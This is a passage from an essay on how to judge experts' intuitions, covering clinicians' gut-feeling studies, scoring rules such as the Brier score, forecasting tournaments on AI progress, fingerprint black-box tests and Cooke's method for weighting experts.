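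The models were more accurate than the psychologists because they were consistent. A psychologist gets tired, bored or distracted, and may rate the same profile differently on another day. Goldberg's equations quantify the effect. A model's accuracy is *G* × *R*ₑ, where *R*ₑ measures how well the best possible weighted sum of the scales predicts the diagnosis and *G* measures how closely the psychologist's weighted sum agrees with that best one. For the average psychologist, *R*ₑ was 0.46 and *G* was 0.68, so his model's accuracy was 0.31. But his actual ratings had a correlation of only 0.77 with his own weighted sum, which cut 0.31 to 0.24. He gained back a little under 0.05 by noticing real patterns that a weighted sum can't express, which brought him to about 0.28. His departures from his own formula therefore contained some insight, but overall they made him less accurate.

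Psychologists at the time believed that such complicated patterns were the key to reading the questionnaire, but an earlier experiment that Goldberg cites makes this a weak defence of their judgment. Yntema and Torgerson taught people a complicated rule with three interacting cues. By the end of training, one person's answers correlated 0.84 with the correct values, and a simple weighted sum fitted to that person's answers correlated 0.89.

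Averaging also reduces inconsistency, since different psychologists rarely have a bad day on the same case. The average of all 29 ratings scored 0.35, slightly better than the 0.33 for a model of that average. With most of the noise gone, the part of the psychologists' judgment that no weighted sum could reproduce was worth keeping. An outsider who heard only one psychologist would have had trouble telling that part from noise.

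However, all of these psychologists worked from 11 numbers on a sheet of paper, so Goldberg's study couldn't test the kind of knowledge Polanyi's medical students gained at the bedside, where they had to learn what a disease looks like.

### A bad feeling about a sick child

General practitioners see many feverish children, almost all of whom recover without trouble. *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) covers 3,890 consecutive children and teenagers whom doctors in Flanders saw with a new illness. At the end of each visit, before any further tests, the doctor recorded whether he or she felt that something was wrong, even without knowing why. The researchers counted "unsure" as yes, and then checked which children had spent at least a day in hospital with a serious infection, such as pneumonia.

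| | Serious infection | No serious infection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad feeling | 13 | 107 | 120 |
| No bad feeling | 8 | 3,762 | 3,770 |
| Total | 21 | 3,869 | 3,890 |

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom a test picks out, and here it was 13 out of 21, or 61.9%. Specificity is the share of the others whom the test correctly leaves alone, here 3,762 out of 3,869, or 97.2%. The base rate was 21 out of 3,890, or 0.54%. From these three figures one can work out how likely a child is to be seriously ill once the doctor reports a bad feeling:

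(0.619 × 0.0054) / (0.619 × 0.0054 + 0.028 × 0.9946) ≈ 0.11

The top of the fraction is the share of all children who are seriously ill and give the doctor a bad feeling. The bottom is the share of all children who give the doctor a bad feeling, whether or not they are seriously ill. The result is about 11%, so roughly eight out of nine bad feelings were false alarms.

Most of the doctors' alarms were false because serious illness was rare, not because the doctors were careless. Only 21 children were seriously ill, and a false alarm rate of under 3% among the nearly 3,900 others produced more than 100 false alarms. Even if the doctors had caught all 21 with the same number of false alarms, the probability that a child they flagged was seriously ill would have risen only to 16%. With the original sensitivity and specificity, that probability would be 54% in a group where 5% of children were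 seriously ill.

A probability of 11% is still about twenty times the base rate, which is reason enough to look again. Van den Bruel and colleagues recommend a full examination, advice from a more experienced colleague and clear instructions to the parents about what to watch for. The absence of a bad feeling is weaker evidence, because a child who gave the doctor no bad feeling still had about a 1 in 470 chance of a serious infection, compared with the base rate of 1 in 185.

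Some of these feelings had ordinary explanations, so the researchers also looked at the 3,369 children whose illness had not seemed serious on clinical assessment. Six of them had a serious infection. Doctors had a bad feeling about two of the six and about 44 of the other children. That gives a likelihood ratio of 25.5, which is very high, but it is based on two children, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 82.

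Doctors' gut feelings were most common when parents said that this illness was different from earlier ones, or when the child was drowsy, didn't laugh or breathed oddly. Experienced doctors had fewer unexplained feelings, and theirs were no more accurate than those of less experienced doctors. Van den Bruel and colleagues suggest that doctors gradually make these signs part of their ordinary assessment. If so, a young doctor with a gut feeling may be responding to the same signs that an older doctor would give as reasons.

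### When the recorded signs account for the feeling

An English study gives less support to gut feelings. In *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues (2018) followed 8,394 children with coughs and respiratory infections. Doctors and nurse practitioners reported a gut feeling that something was wrong in 20% of cases. Of those children, 1.8% went into hospital within 30 days, compared with 0.7% of the rest. The study's counts imply that the feeling had a sensitivity of about 38% and a specificity of about 80%.

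The clinicians had also written down the signs they found. When Turnbull and colleagues took these and the child's history into account, the feeling no longer predicted admission. The odds of admission after a bad feeling went from 2.5 times as high before the adjustment to 1.1 times as high after it. Wheezing and recession (the skin around the ribs pulling inward as the child breathes) accounted for much of this drop. The clinicians seem to have been using their feeling as a summary of things they had already noticed.

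The results may differ from those in Flanders partly because the clinicians meant different things by "something is wrong". Flemish doctors reported it for 3% of children and English clinicians for 20%, so the English clinicians probably included many children who were plainly ill. Also, only 78 children in the English study were admitted to hospital, so the study could have missed a modest effect. When the analysis was limited to admissions within a week, the adjusted odds ratio was 1.6, with a range that included both no effect and a threefold increase.

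*Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* (2019) found that a doctor's impression that an illness was mild predicted the absence of serious bacterial infection. A doctor's alarm was of limited value, especially from doctors still in training.

### Family doctors who suspect cancer

Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the role of GPs’ gut feelings in diagnosing cancer*, combined four studies of general practitioners (GPs). The odds of a cancer diagnosis were about four times as high when the GP had recorded a gut feeling, with a plausible range of 2.3 to 7.9. The studies disagreed considerably, as one can see by working out sensitivity and specificity from the counts in the review:

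| Patients | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancer after a gut feeling | Cancer without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish GPs' patients | 27% | 94% | 3.1% | 0.5% |
| Norwegian GPs' patients | 71% | 72% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Patients with abdominal symptoms in six countries | 50% | 83% | 5.8% | 1.3% |
| Danish patients already referred with vague symptoms | 33% | 79% | 24% | 14% |

The Norwegian GPs caught far more of the cancers than the Danish GPs in the top row, and raised far more false alarms. This could reflect how readily they said "I suspect cancer" more than how skilled they were. In the last row, the patients had already reached a special cancer clinic, so cancer was common and the feeling raised its probability less than twofold.

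These studies also counted suspicions that GPs could easily have explained. For example, a GP who suspects cancer because a patient has lost ten kilos without trying isn't relying on tacit knowledge.

*Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value* (Oliva-Fanlo, March and colleagues, 2022) used a standard questionnaire to record the feelings of 155 Spanish GPs about 1,487 adults. The GPs felt alarm in 22% of consultations. Within two months, 4.6% of the patients they could follow had a new diagnosis of cancer or another serious disease. Alarm had a sensitivity of 59% and a specificity of 79%, and 12% of the patients who caused it received such a diagnosis.

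That is almost the same probability as in Flanders, although the Flemish doctors' feelings distinguished serious disease from other illness far better, with a likelihood ratio of 22 compared with 2.8 in Spain. The probabilities were similar because serious disease was more than eight times as common among the Spanish patients. Someone who knew only that about one alarm in nine was right couldn't tell which group of doctors had the better intuition.

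More recent work shows that GPs can miss serious disease even in patients who have had cancer before. *Clinical assessment of recurrent cancer* (2026) looked back at 469 Danish patients whose cancer had returned. At the relevant visit, their GPs had suspected cancer in 48% of them, some other serious disease in 21%, and nothing serious in the remaining 30%. The study included only patients with a recurrence, so it can't show how many false alarms the same GPs raised.

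### Overall impression and scoring rules for a clot in the lung

Pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung, is a better test because doctors estimate its risk both with several scoring rules and from their overall impression, which they call gestalt. *Accuracy of physicians' intuitive risk estimation in the diagnostic management* (van Maanen, Martens and colleagues, 2023) pooled the individual records of more than 20,000 patients. About 29% of the patients whom doctors thought likely to have a clot had one, compared with 9% of the others. The doctors' judgment had a sensitivity of about 74% and a specificity of about 61%, which gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.9.

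Scoring rules for pulmonary embolism don't clearly do better than doctors' judgment. *Diagnosis of Pulmonary Embolism*, a 2024 review, reports that experienced doctors' impressions have been about as accurate as the rules in a few studies, and that the accuracy of inexperienced doctors' impressions is more doubtful. In one comparison with 1,038 patients, doctors' overall impression, or gestalt, outperformed both standard scores, the Wells and the revised Geneva.

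Medson, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing ‘clinical hunch’ against clinical decision support systems*, favored the rules. They reviewed the records of 1,566 patients whom doctors at a Swedish hospital had sent for a lung scan. Scans ordered on a hunch found a clot in 15% of cases, while the rules would have selected groups in which 18% to 26% had one. But the study counted a scan as a hunch if the records mentioned no rule and the patient had not had a D-dimer test, a blood test for clotting. Most of the rules depend on that test, so doctors acting on a hunch had less information than those rules use. The study also left out every patient whom a doctor had sensibly decided not to scan.

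The Wells score also includes the doctor's opinion. A patient gets three points if the doctor judges a clot to be at least as likely as any other diagnosis, and needs only five points to count as high risk. Some of the score's accuracy therefore comes from the doctor's judgment.

The results in medicine look different from Meehl's. Diagnostic rules have rarely outperformed doctors' judgment in direct comparisons, and the two often differ mainly in how readily they diagnose illness. One likely reason is that a rule can only combine the signs it has. *Signs and symptoms of serious illness in adults with acute abdominal pain* (2024) found that most individual signs, including classic textbook ones, had little or no diagnostic value, while the doctor's overall diagnosis was the strongest indicator of serious illness.

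### Nurses who are worried

Some hospitals let nurses call an emergency team when they are worried about a patient, even if the patient's pulse and blood pressure look normal. Kahneman and Klein mention nurses in neonatal intensive care who recognized dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive. Their account doesn't include times when a nurse worried and the baby was fine, so we can't use it to calculate a likelihood ratio.

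*Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti et al., 2025) tested an indirect measure of nurses' worry. Uneasy nurses tend to check a patient more often and write more notes, and a computer system turned these habits into a risk score. In a trial covering about 60,000 hospital stays, patients on the wards that received the score had roughly a third lower risk of death than those on the other wards. This supports using nurses' concern as a signal, but the trial tested the whole system, including doctors' responses to its warnings, and doesn't show how often a worried nurse is right.

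### Are these comparisons fair?

Many of the clinicians in Meehl's review had extra information, such as an interview, and were still less accurate than the formulas. This counts against the objection that formulas do better only because researchers choose tasks where everything important is already a number. The objection is partly right, since Goldberg's study used such a task.

A sceptic can say that doctors with gut feelings were simply using information the rule didn't have. That hardly matters for deciding whether to act on the feeling, but it does matter for deciding whether one needs the expert's feeling or only her observations. The observations were enough in the English study but not in the Spanish one, where the odds of serious disease were 5.6 times as high when the doctor felt alarm, and still 5.3 times as high after the researchers allowed for age, sex, the type and length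 of the visit and whether the patient had any symptom associated with cancer. That is a coarse list, though, and a longer one might have explained more of the difference.

The more serious problem is that a GP's gut feeling affects who gets tested. In the Norwegian study, GPs investigated 89.5% of patients when they had a gut feeling and 30.6% when they didn't. Suppose the feeling predicted nothing, so 20 in every 1,000 patients in each group had cancer. If cancers were found only through investigation, GPs would find about 18 per 1,000 in the first group and 6 in the second, and the feeling would appear to triple the risk.

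The actual Norwegian figures were 3.8% and 0.6%, a ratio of about six. Dividing each by the share of patients investigated gives 4.3% and 2.0%, so the feeling would still be associated with about twice the risk. This probably overcorrects, because many cancers are eventually found whether or not the GP suspects them. But it suggests that the feeling was informative, though considerably less so than it appears from the raw figures.

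The Flemish study has the same weakness, because doctors referred children more often when they had a bad feeling, and hospitals then did more tests. Antibiotics could have biased the English results in the opposite direction. Clinicians gave them to 82% of the children they felt uneasy about and 26% of the rest. If the drugs kept some children out of hospital, some correct feelings would have been counted as false alarms, although Turnbull and colleagues cite two studies in which antibiotics did not reduce admissions.

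### When to use the rule, the expert or both

If good records of outcomes exist and the new case resembles the old ones, the formula should usually make the prediction. The expert still has to supply its inputs, for example by listening for a wheeze in a child's chest. Goldberg thought clinicians should spend their time finding new signs and better ways to combine them.

When there are no outcomes to fit a formula to, one can still ask several experts and average their answers. In Goldberg's data, averaging raised accuracy from 0.28 to 0.35, a larger gain than modelling each psychologist produced. But it takes much more of the experts' time. When that time is scarce, a model of one expert, or of the group's average, is a less demanding substitute.

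An expert should overrule a formula when she knows a decisive fact that it leaves out. In Meehl's example, a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but his doctor knows that he has just broken his leg. Experts can easily believe they know such a fact when they don't. In the Swedish hospital, 94 patients had a lung scan and a negative D-dimer test, and doctors ordered 55 of the scans after the D-dimer result was available. Three of the 94 patients had a clot, all in small branches of the arteries.

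The expert's impression can also be part of the rule. Van den Bruel and Thompson describe a rule for serious infection in children that uses four signs: the doctor's gut feeling that something is wrong, shortness of breath, a temperature above 39.5°C, and diarrhoea in a child between one and two and a half. A child with any of them needs a closer look. The rule's sensitivity is 97% and its specificity 87%. At the Flemish base rate, a child with none of the four signs has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of a serious infection, compared with 1 in 470 if the doctor's lack of a bad feeling is the only information. But the rule flags 13% of the children who are not seriously ill, while gut feeling alone flags 3%. The rule was also derived from the same Flemish children, and rules often do worse on new patients.

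An expert's impression belongs in a rule if adding it to the other factors improves predictions for new cases. The expert should record her impression before anyone knows the outcome, and preferably before she sees the rule's prediction, since she may otherwise just repeat it.

The researcher's colleague could try a crude version of this. If she wrote down her doubts about earlier projects at the time, he could give each project one point each for a small dataset, a new team and an untried method. Then he could check whether, among projects with two points, the ones she had doubted failed more often than the ones she had liked. If they did not, the score already accounts for whatever she was noticing. With only forty projects, though, he could detect only a large difference.

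## Score the expert's past judgments, or set a test

If the researcher had put a probability on each of her earlier doubts, her colleague could score them without comparing her to a rule. He can't score a note saying "I'm worried about this one", because it fits either outcome. The CIA analyst Sherman Kent learned this in 1951, after his colleagues had all agreed to write that an invasion of Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When he asked what they had meant, their answers ranged from a 20% chance to an 80% chance. For someone else to be able to score a forecast, it has to include an event, a deadline and a probability.

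### The Brier and logarithmic scores

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed scoring a probability forecast by squaring the gap between it and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the average over many forecasts, and lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

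The squaring gives people a reason to be honest. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but says *q*. The score she should expect is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term doesn't depend on what she says, so she does best by making *q* equal to *p*. Using the unsquared gap would reward exaggeration. A forecaster who believed the chance was 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying so and only 0.30 for saying 100%.

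The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It also rewards honesty, but it penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does. When an event fails to happen, a forecaster who said 90% scores 2.3, one who said 99% scores 4.6, and one who said 100% scores infinity. Their Brier scores are 0.81, 0.98 and 1. The logarithmic score is probably the better choice for anyone who would lose everything by trusting a false certainty.

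*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) names two qualities that improve a Brier score, calibration and resolution. Resolution is close to what we have called discrimination. Suppose it rains on 24 days out of 100. A forecaster who says 24% every day has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.18. Another says 80% on 20 of the days, and it rains on 16 of them. She says 10% on the other 80, and it rains on 8. She is just as well calibrated, but her score is better, at 0.10, because she can tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

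Scores on different sets of questions are hard to compare. The doctor who reassured all 1,000 patients has a Brier score of 0.001, which looks superb, but anyone who knew the base rate would score as well. An expert's score is useful when compared with another person's score, or a rule's, on the same questions.

### Weather forecasters and political experts

In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler (1977) examined several years of rain forecasts from Chicago. When forecasters said 30%, it rained close to 30% of the time, and the agreement was nearly as good at other percentages. The forecasters could start from computer predictions, and their profession had been giving the public percentages since the 1960s, with feedback the next day.

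Political experts rarely get such practice. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed about how the cold war was going and what would happen next. Their disagreement raised the question of what the word "expert" meant (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Tetlock began asking them for probabilities. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Most questions offered three outcomes, such as whether a country's debt would rise, fall or stay about the same.

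About 15% of the events that the experts had called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and about a quarter of the events they had called certain did not. Their forecasts were only a little more accurate than giving each outcome the same probability, and clearly less accurate than rules that only extended recent trends. The experts who explained everything with one big idea did worst, particularly on long-range questions in their own specialty. Those who drew on many ideas and often qualified their claims did better, though television producers tended to prefer the experts with one big idea.

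The political questions were harder than the meteorologists' questions, and some may have had no valid cues at all, so the comparison doesn't by itself show that meteorologists have better judgment. But difficulty excuses only poor discrimination, not overconfidence. An expert who knows that a question is hard can say 40%, and Tetlock's experts could have done so instead of saying "impossible".

### What the Good Judgment tournaments found

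From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a forecasting contest on questions such as whether a particular leader would leave office by a given date. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and scored each one's forecasts. Each year it named the top 2% superforecasters.

In a contest with thousands of people, some will reach the top by luck, and they should fall back the following year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that the superforecasters as a group instead extended their lead, perhaps partly because they now worked in teams with each other. *Superforecasting* (Tetlock and Gardner, 2015) puts the correlation between a person's accuracy in one year and the next at about 0.65,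 and reports that some 30% of superforecasters dropped out of the top group each year. A year's record is therefore good evidence of skill, though it still reflects a fair amount of luck. An hour of training in probability also improved scores by roughly 10%.

Most of these people were not specialists in the countries they forecast. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) summarizes the wider literature as showing that superforecasters are rare and that subject experts are often poor forecasters in their own area.

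The volunteers could also write down their reasons, so researchers could check whether good reasons went with good forecasts. In *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?* (2022), Karvetski and colleagues used software to analyze these texts and found that the best forecasters more often compared the case with a class of similar cases, wrote more about the past, and tried harder to reconcile opposing considerations. In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), Zong, Ritter and Hovy could predict from the language alone who was skilled.

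This counts slightly against the researcher with the unexplained 90%, because what she says looks nothing like those texts. But the pattern holds only on average over thousands of explanations, and the project's training told some volunteers to look for comparison cases, so part of the pattern may reflect who paid attention in training. People can also learn to write "the base rate is about 20%" without becoming more accurate.

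### Who misjudged AI progress, and by how much

Scoring forecasts about AI has been slow. The funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress in 2019, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023 (Prieto, 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*).

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. It included 172 questions, of which 38 have now resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

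| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected too little, and the superforecasters expected least. If we treat each group as a single forecaster and multiply the four ratios, the results favour the experts by about 65 to 1. That is far too generous, because all four questions largely depended on whether language models would improve quickly. The experts were right about one big thing more than about four small ones. (The Olympiad result also featured in a public bet between the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky.)

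The same tournament had the opposite result on climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been 0.32 million, and the experts' had been 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster technical progress in both fields, which made them look better on AI and worse on carbon capture. Across all 38 questions, the gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

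In both groups, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which was enough to slightly beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

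*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, which surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public every month and puts the same questions to superforecasters. At the end of 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the hard part then contained only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved. The error is still large, because the median expert expected that score to take five years.

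The research group METR rates AI systems by the length of software task they complete 80% of the time, measured in the hours a human expert would need. In spring 2026 the panel forecast the record on this measure, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and superforecasters 3.5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model.

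A survey that asked 421 volunteers to forecast AI progress in 2025 gave less lopsided results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the volunteers as mostly junior people, half of whom expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030. The group's median forecasts were almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one.

| Forecasters | Quantity | Median forecast | Outcome |
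|---|---|---|---|
| Panel experts | LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), 2026 | 14% | at least 33%, around the turn of the year |
| Panel experts | METR's 80% task length, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May |
| Volunteers | FrontierMath (hard mathematics), 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Volunteers | Cybench (computer security), 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Volunteers | SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
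| Volunteers | Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Volunteers | Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Volunteers who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well in their forecasts for 2025 as those who expected them later. We therefore couldn't have used their views on when such machines would arrive to decide whose forecasts to trust.

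Some people overestimated AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI systems taking over AI research within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that its measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, ranks the groups over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies mostly overestimated it a little. Todd sits on the panel and chose which forecasts to compare, but he includes two of his own that predicted much slower progress than occurred.

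The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving something like one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026.

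The superforecasters seem to have noticed their error. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, those who answered both times raised their rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did. Their median date for eight-hour tasks is now 2028, two years earlier than the experts'. We won't know whether they have corrected enough until the next scores are in.

Anyone scoring an expert in 2026 can also compare the expert's forecasts with an AI's, which is a stronger baseline than a trend line. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found no statistically reliable difference between the best AI systems and the superforecasters' median forecast on ForecastBench, a running test of forecasts about world events. An expert whose probabilities only match a cheap AI forecast adds nothing on questions of that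 kind.

### Fourteen out of twenty

Most experts have never entered a tournament, and all an outsider can do is collect what they have said. Suppose the colleague finds 20 claims that the researcher made at 90% confidence, and 14 of them came true. If she were calibrated, 18 should have. The chance that a calibrated expert would get 14 or fewer is

Σ C(20, *k*) × 0.9^*k* × 0.1^(20−*k*), summed over *k* from 0 to 14, ≈ 0.011

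or about 1%. Bad luck is possible but not a good explanation. We can compare it with the idea that claims she makes at 90% really come true 70% of the time. Each success is slightly more likely at 90%, and each failure is three times as likely at 70%:

(0.7/0.9)¹⁴ × (0.3/0.1)⁶ ≈ 0.030 × 729 ≈ 22

So the record favours 70% over 90% by a likelihood ratio of about 22 to 1. If the colleague started out 10 to 1 confident that she was calibrated, he should now put the odds at about 2 to 1 that she isn't.

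Her Brier score is (14 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81)/20 = 0.25, the same as if she had said 50% every time. Her logarithmic score is 0.76, which is worse than the 0.69 she would have got by saying 50%. If she had said 70% every time, her Brier score would have been 0.21 and her logarithmic score 0.61. The difference between the logarithmic scores for 90% and 70%, summed over the 20 claims, is 3.07, and *e*^3.07 is about 22 again. Comparing two forecasters by total logarithmic score amounts to computing the likelihood ratio between them.

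Her judgment can still be useful. If claims like hers come true 30% of the time, a hit rate of 70% is impressive, and the colleague can read her "90%" as 70%. He shouldn't treat 70% as exact, because the same record favours it over 80% by less than 2 to 1.

He would learn very little from one or two claims. A single success favours a 90% success rate over 70% by only 9 to 7, so a story about one correct call is weak evidence of an expert's accuracy. A single failure favours 70% by 3 to 1, but a calibrated expert still gets one claim in ten wrong, and at least one of two wrong 19% of the time. It would take 13 successes in a row to favour 90% as strongly as her actual record favours 70%.

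The arithmetic also assumes the claims are independent. If six of the researcher's projects failed because one supplier went bankrupt, that is closer to one mistake than six.

### Which predictions people remember

Twenty claims recalled from memory are much weaker evidence than twenty recorded in a notebook. If the researcher remembers all 14 of her successes but only two of her six failures, she will report 14 out of 16, or 88%, and sincerely believe that she is calibrated. A rival who remembers all of the researcher's failures but only half of her successes will just as sincerely report 7 out of 13, or 54%.

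Selecting people for their past successes can also make luck look like skill. If 100 pundits each make five predictions with a 50% chance of being right, about three will get all five right by luck, and those three will be the ones invited on television.

Extreme predictions usually fail, so a website that selects them can distort a record in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger (2026) logs what it calls the "loudest" public predictions about AI, which tend to be extreme. Of the five it had settled by September, only one had come true. The failures include claims that radiologists would be obsolete and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. A reader would conclude that people exaggerate AI progress, but the panels, which ask everyone the same questions in advance, mostly found that people underestimate it.

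The solution is to fix the list of questions before anyone knows the answers, and to let neither the expert nor her critics choose which ones count. The questions also need exact wording. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. In June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count because the models had already been released. Without written criteria, people on both sides would have claimed that the suspension proved them right.

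### Black-box tests

Often there is no record to score, because the expert never wrote down her judgments or nobody learned how the cases turned out. An outsider can then create one by testing her on cases whose answers he knows and she doesn't.

Fingerprint examiners are the best-known example. They compare a smudged print from a crime scene with a clean one from a suspect and decide whether both came from the same finger. They can point to matching details, but no rule sets how many are enough, so they have to use judgment. For decades, some told courts that their method had an error rate of zero. In 2004, FBI examiners matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer who had nothing to do with the attack.

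In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery and colleagues (2011) gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 744. The researchers knew which pairs matched. They ignored how the examiners reached their answers, which makes this a black-box test.

Among 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, examiners wrongly declared a match six times, or 0.1%. They wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of comparisons of prints from the same finger, and 85% of the examiners did so at least once. Other examiners judged the same pairs and none repeated a false match, so a second independent examiner would have caught all six.

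In 2016, *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, a report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, argued that only such tests, which it called black-box studies, can establish the accuracy of a method that depends on human judgment. Neither long experience nor agreement among practitioners, it said, can replace them. The council accepted fingerprint comparison but calculated the error rate more strictly. Leaving out the cases where examiners reached no conclusion, it put the rate of false matches in the study at 1 in 604 and said the true rate could be as high as 1 in 306. Based on a smaller study from Miami, the rate could be as high as 1 in 18. The council found only one suitable study of matching bullets to guns and wanted more, and it thought bite-mark comparison was unlikely ever to pass.

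The fingerprint examiners knew they were being tested and may have been more careful than usual. The pairs must also resemble those in real casework, because a court can't use a good score on easy prints to judge how accurate an examiner is on hard ones.

The colleague could do something similar with 50 old project plans from another institution, 25 of which failed. He would remove the names and dates and ask the researcher to mark the ones she thinks failed, without telling her how many did. Suppose she marks 20 of the failures and five of the successes. Her likelihood ratio is then 4, although with so few plans the true figure could plausibly be from about 2 to 9. The main danger is that she recognizes a plan and remembers what happened. Researchers have begun to run similar tests on people who predict the results of AI experiments.

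### Cooke's method for weighting several experts

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, worked out how to use such test questions to combine the estimates of experts who disagree about a quantity, such as how fast a dam will erode. He set out the method in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), and engineers and regulators have used it for questions about nuclear accidents, volcanoes and foodborne disease.

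The analyst first writes ten or more seed questions from the experts' own field, with answers that the analyst knows or will soon know but the experts do not. For every question, seed or real, each expert gives three numbers that she thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These numbers divide the possible values into four ranges, and over many questions the true value should fall in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

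The analyst then measures how far each expert's results depart from those shares. If *s*ᵢ is the share of true values that actually fell in range *i*, *p*ᵢ is the expected share and there are *N* seed questions, the quantity

2*N* Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom if the expert is calibrated. Her calibration score is the probability that a calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Here are three invented experts with ten seed questions each:

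| Expert | True values in the four ranges | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 |
| Ben | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 |
| Carla | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 |

Carla's outer numbers should enclose the truth nine times in ten, and they did so four times.

An expert could be well calibrated just by giving very wide ranges, so the method also gives her an information score, which is higher when her ranges are narrow compared with the spread of everyone's answers. Her weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if her calibration score is below a cutoff. If Anna's information score is 1 and Ben's is 2, their weights are 0.83 and 0.20, or about 80% and 20% of the total. With a cutoff of 0.05, Carla's weight is zero, however narrow her ranges are.

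Finally, the analyst uses these weights to average the experts' probabilities on the real question. If Anna sees a 30% chance that the dam will erode by more than a metre and Ben sees 80%, the combined answer is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 80% = 40%. An unweighted average would be 55%.

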